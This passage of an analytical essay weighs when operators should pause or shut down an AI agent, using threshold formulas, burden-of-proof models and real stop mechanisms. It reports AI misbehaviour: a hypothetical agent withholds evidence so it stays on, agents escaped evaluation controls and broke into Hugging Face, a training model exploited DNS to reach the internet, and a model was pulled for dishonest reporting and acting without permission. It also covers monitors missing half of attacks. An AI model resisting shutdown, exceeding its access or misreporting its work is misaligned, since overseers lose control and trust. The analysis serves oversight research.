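The operator may be able to pause the agent and find out. Suppose the pause reveals for certain whether the agent would do harm. The operator then resumes a safe agent and switches off a harmful one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, whatever the size of h. Without the pause, the operator's best option is worth 5 if h is 40 and 0 if h is 200. The pause is therefore worth 4 in the first case and 9 in the second. In general it is worth

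min{p × h, (1 − p) × b},

which has the same form as Δ for a system with a faultless operator.

These values are upper limits, since they leave out the cost of the pause and assume a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check detects 80% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe ones. With h at 40, an operator who follows the result expects

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.3,

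so the pause is worth 2.3 instead of 4. With h at 200 it is worth 4.1 instead of 9.

If a perfect check lowers the operator's payoff by c, pausing is the best of the three options whenever p is between c/h and 1 − c/b. With c at 1 and h at 40, this range is 0.025 to 0.9, and the threshold of 0.2 is well inside it. An operator who can pause with little loss will therefore seldom need to choose between running the agent and switching it off on the present evidence. The threshold matters most when there is no time for a check or when a check would reveal nothing.

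### The costs of stopping and of waiting

The discussion so far has assumed that switching off has no downside and that the system does no harm before the operator decides. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a meeting at the UK's Foreign Office, explains why both assumptions may be false. It sets aside whether a system has a motive to resist and describes six properties that can make any system hard to switch off.

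One of these is dependence. People build other things on a useful system, so removing it damages those things too. If switching off costs s, the threshold rises to

(b + s) / (b + h).

In the hospital, with h at 40, an s of 10 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4. An s of 40 raises it to 1, and then no evidence of danger would justify stopping the agent. (If the agent has interests of its own, harm to them would also count towards s.)

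The people who would suffer from a shutdown also have a reason to oppose it, so the essay raises the question of who the "we" in its title is. It predicts that this kind of resistance will be the first serious obstacle in practice, and that emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic need. One remedy is to plan ahead for the loss. For example, a hospital can keep s low by having an engineer on call who can install patches by hand. But a standby can also make conflict more likely with a system that has its own goals, as in the trust-or-preempt game.

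Waiting is worth less when a harmful agent can act quickly. Suppose the operator investigates while the agent keeps running, and let w be the probability that a harmful agent does its damage before the investigation ends. Waiting is then worth 9 − 4w if h is 40 and 9 − 20w if h is 200. In the second case, waiting is worse than switching the agent off at once if w is above 0.45. Pausing the agent first avoids this loss if the pause takes effect before the damage is done.

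Hidden harm is a different problem, because investigators may find nothing and the operator may restart a harmful agent. The essay treats speed and concealment as two aspects of the same problem, since someone who notices a danger early has time to deal with it even if it develops quickly. It also points out that observing a system's behaviour can never give a general guarantee without some understanding of how the system works. An investigation that finds nothing should lower p, but not to zero.

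The other three properties are redundancy, the system's ability to defend itself, and its tendency to spread or copy itself. They mainly affect whether a shutdown would succeed. Spreading also affects when to attempt one. A system that is making copies will be harder to stop later, so the operator should act at a lower probability of harm than the formula gives.

### Burden and standard of proof

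In many disputes nobody has trustworthy values for p, b and h. Courts often have the same problem and still have to reach a verdict. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the question stays undecided, and the *standard of proof* determines how strong a case must be to succeed. A *presumption* is a conclusion that is accepted until the other side meets its burden, such as innocence in a criminal trial.

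Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, define these ideas formally. They named the model after a Greek sceptic. In it, every argument supports or opposes a statement, and the model keeps track of whether anyone has questioned, accepted or rejected each statement. An argument can have three types of premise:

| Premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it | Hospital example |
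|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if the arguments so far establish it | The same | The log records access outside the agent's permission |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds only if the arguments establish it | The authorisation was still in force |
| Exception | Doesn't block the argument unless the arguments establish it | The same | The access had special authorisation |

The word "assumption" has a narrower meaning here than in assumption-based argumentation, where an assumption holds until somebody establishes its contrary. In Carneades, asking about an assumption is enough to suspend it. In *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, an earlier version, Gordon and Walton called such premises presumptions. Gordon and colleagues dropped the name because questioning a legal presumption isn't enough to remove it.

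An argument stands if all its premises hold and none of its exceptions does. A statement is acceptable if it meets the standard of proof that applies to it. Gordon and colleagues define three standards, from weakest to strongest:

- *Scintilla of evidence*: at least one argument for the statement stands.
- *Best argument*: an argument for the statement stands and ranks above every standing argument against it.
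- *Dialectical validity*: at least one argument for the statement stands and no argument against it does.

Lawyers also divide the burden of proof into the *burden of production*, the duty to put forward some evidence, and the *burden of persuasion*, the duty to convince whoever decides. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a murder trial in which the prosecution has established a deliberate killing and the defendant pleads self-defence. A witness testifies that the victim attacked with a knife, which meets the defendant's burden of production. A second witness then testifies that the defendant had time to run away, and neither testimony outranks the other. This tie favours the defendant in a criminal court, because the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the killing wasn't self-defence. In a civil court the defendant would have to persuade the court that it was, so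 the tie would count against the defendant.

The choice of premise type matters when the agent knows more than the operator. An agent that wants to stay on may argue that the log entry came from an authorised test (C) and keep quiet about the expired authorisation (D). If the validity of the authorisation is an assumption of C, the operator only has to ask about it, and C fails until somebody produces a late enough end date. If expiry is an exception to C, C holds until the operator finds evidence of it.

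Gordon and colleagues follow the principle that the party with better access to the evidence bears the burden of production. Here that party is the agent, so validity should be an assumption, and the operator doesn't need to estimate what the agent's silence means. A drawback is that C also fails when an honest agent can't find the record.

### Which way a tie should fall

The hospital accepts that the agent exceeded its permission but is still undecided between argument A, for leaving it on to install the patch, and argument B, for switching it off. Carneades treats these as an argument against and an argument for a single statement, "the operator should switch the agent off". If neither outranks the other, the result depends on the standard of proof:

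| Standard for "switch the agent off" | Is it met? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Yes, but the case for leaving the agent on meets it too | Undecided |
| Best argument | No | The agent stays on |
| Dialectical validity | No | The agent stays on |
| Best argument, with the burden on leaving it on | Yes | The agent goes off |

The last row uses the standard that Gordon and colleagues apply to self-defence in the criminal trial. The statement is acceptable unless the best argument against it outranks the best argument for it. A default of "on" and a default of "off" therefore differ only in which side has to show that its argument is stronger.

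This also settles questions that depend on the tie. For example, the proposal that the agent should run tonight's backup was undecided because of the objection that the agent might be off by then. In Carneades, if the default is "on", nobody has established that the agent will be off, so the objection fails and the agent can run the backup.

There are three good arguments for a default of "off". First, the hospital can usually restart an agent it stopped by mistake, but it can't always undo the damage from one it wrongly left running. Second, the agent tends to hold much of the evidence. Third, under a default of "on", an agent can stay on by producing a single objection that nobody knows how to rank, which a persuasive system could do easily.

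Those who favour a default of "on" can reply that anyone who wants to interrupt a service patients rely on should have to show sufficient reason. Under a default of "off", an unresolved suspicion is enough to shut the system down, so an attacker could stop the hospital from patching its network by planting a false log entry. Frequent shutdowns on weak grounds would also make cooperation worth less to a system with its own goals, as in Saklakov's model.

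The threshold formula helps somewhat in choosing between "off" and "on". When two arguments tie, the operator often can't confidently put the probability of harm below 0.2, though a tie doesn't mean that the probability is one half. If stopping the agent causes no loss and h is 40, the threshold is 0.2, which is a reason to prefer "off". If stopping causes a loss of 30, the threshold is 0.8, and the operator would need much more than an unresolved suspicion. A hospital could sensibly adopt "off" for agents it can easily do without and "on" for the few that it can't.

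The standard can also depend on how drastic the decision is. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a weak standard may be right early in a dispute and a stronger one later. A hospital could use the "scintilla of evidence" standard for pausing an agent, "best argument" for switching it off, and "dialectical validity" for deleting it. Tonight's tie would then justify only a pause. If the pause produced no new evidence, the hospital would still need a default.

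Carneades has limits as a guide to this decision. Gordon and colleagues designed it for disputes about whether to accept a claim, and leave open whether it suits deliberation about what to do. They don't claim that their standards match those of any court, and they have no settled account of "beyond reasonable doubt". The model also needs someone to rank the arguments, as a jury does in a trial. When the operator has figures for p, b and h, the threshold can supply the ranking. A tie then arises only if p is exactly at the threshold, so the default matters mainly when those figures are missing.

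### Reports that contradict each other

The operator may have to decide which of several reports to believe before ranking arguments. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an *adjudicator*, an AI that receives inconsistent reports from other AI systems and gives people a recommendation with its justification. In the paper's scenario, a military squad suspects that terrorists are using a former hospital, but civilians may be inside. A high-altitude drone, two low-altitude drones (one faulty) and a radar that works through walls give conflicting reports about who is there.

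The adjudicator sorts each claim into one of four levels:

1. At least one other source believes the claim.
2. Believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
3. Believing it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite.
4. Every source believes it.

Other things being equal, one attitude is more reasonable than another if more sources hold it. Suppose three of the hospital's monitoring tools report a breach, two have no view, and the agent denies it. "There was a breach" reaches level 3, because three is more than two and more than one. "There was no breach" stays at level 1, because more sources withhold judgement than deny the breach. (Taken literally, the definition as Bringsjord and colleagues state it lets one believer match any number of doubters, which would put both claims at level 3. Their explanation makes clear that they intend a count.)

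Counting reports is a reasonable start when the sources are independent and about equally reliable, but the hospital's three tools may all be reading the same log. If a report is five times as likely when there was a breach as when there wasn't, three independent reports multiply the odds of a breach by 125, while three copies of one report multiply them by only 5. If the system can run several monitors of its own, their reports could also outnumber the rest. The operator should therefore find out where each report came from before counting it.

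Bringsjord and colleagues also object to Dung's treatment of arguments as points without internal structure, because they want a program to be able to check every step of an argument. The levels don't determine what to do, but an operator could tie them to a standard of proof, for example by pausing an agent at level 1 and switching it off only at level 3.

### Stop functions and alarms in practice

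Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For the hospital, that would rule out a button that left half the infusion pumps on the old software. The article doesn't specify how likely harm must be before someone presses the button, or who has to prove what. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), an amending law has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

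Companies have built their own shutdown procedures, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described several in September 2026. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The switch also blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. Halting one request is usually much less disruptive than halting everything, so the operator can do it on weaker evidence.

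The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. The hardware would then be off by default, so a system would stop if nobody renewed its licence. But the think tank acknowledges that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips, and that existing versions need better protection against attack.

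Every such procedure depends on someone noticing a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caught 50% of malicious behaviour in a test with 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, it caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

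A monitor that misses half of all harmful behaviour offers limited reassurance when it raises no alarm. If the probability of harm was 0.1 beforehand, the absence of an alarm lowers it only to about 0.053. That is well below the threshold of 0.2 for a harm of 40, but still above the threshold of 0.048 for a harm of 200. The attacks were designed for the test, so the monitor might do better or worse against ordinary misbehaviour.

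OpenAI's procedure includes an explicit burden of proof. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards. If the monitor identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

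In the terms of Carneades, the alarm meets the burden of production, and anyone who wants the activity to continue then has the burden of persuasion. The standard is high, because showing that the alarm is probably false isn't enough. This makes sense if the possible harm is much larger than the harm of interrupting an experiment. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

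A 30-minute deadline is useful only if harm takes longer than that. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident with its new safeguards, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to respond, though OpenAI was testing its safeguards on an incident it already understood. A faster attack could be over before anyone had read the alarm.

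OpenAI has since shortened parts of the process. Work in its training environment now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once someone gives the order, a research model stops producing output within 35 seconds. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that this control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research project having its own working stop function. An automatic stop removes the delay, but also the chance for a person to recognise a false alarm first. That trade is worth making when an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours of training, but not when it might leave patients without a service.

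### Pauses and safety cases

In 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its own models several times. The first case involved a model for long-running tasks that some staff were using internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. This resembles the pause in the hospital example, because OpenAI stopped the model to learn something and resumed once it had.

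After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted all research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and it reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

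On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and got limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

That month OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different kind of reason. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. By his account, users lost little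 when the model was withheld, so even modest evidence of harm was enough to justify withholding it.

In each of these cases OpenAI needed a reason to stop. On 28 September it proposed reversing that burden in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Under such a rule, developers would have to stop a run if the question of its safety were undecided.

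OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also lists practical measures in the proposed guidelines, such as an alert that automatically pauses the affected run and storage that keeps anyone from altering the record of what agents did. Such storage would also protect the hospital's log from tampering by an agent.

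The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a finished model. It is easiest to justify placing the burden of proof on those who want to keep a system running while it is still being trained. No hospital relies on a half-trained model, so stopping mostly causes delay, while the potential harm from continuing is large and hard to estimate. The consequences for the developer can still be considerable. OpenAI reports great expense and delay from its new security requirements, and a developer that stops alone may fall behind its competitors.

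By November OpenAI had extended the idea. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. These reviews put the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a model to the next stage. For a model already in public use, the burden is again on whoever wants to stop it, unless an alarm or a further rule shifts it.

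A burden of persuasion also requires an audience to persuade. In *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), a later development of Carneades, the audience may be the other party to the dispute or a neutral third party. In OpenAI's process, it is largely the company itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. These people aren't neutral about whether OpenAI's training should go ahead, though they may still judge well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That would move the decision further from any one company but keep it within the industry.

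OpenAI has since called for shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor what counts as passing. It therefore places the burden of proof on developers without setting a standard of proof. If any evidence at all were enough, the standard would be a scintilla of evidence, and a run could continue despite strong evidence against it.
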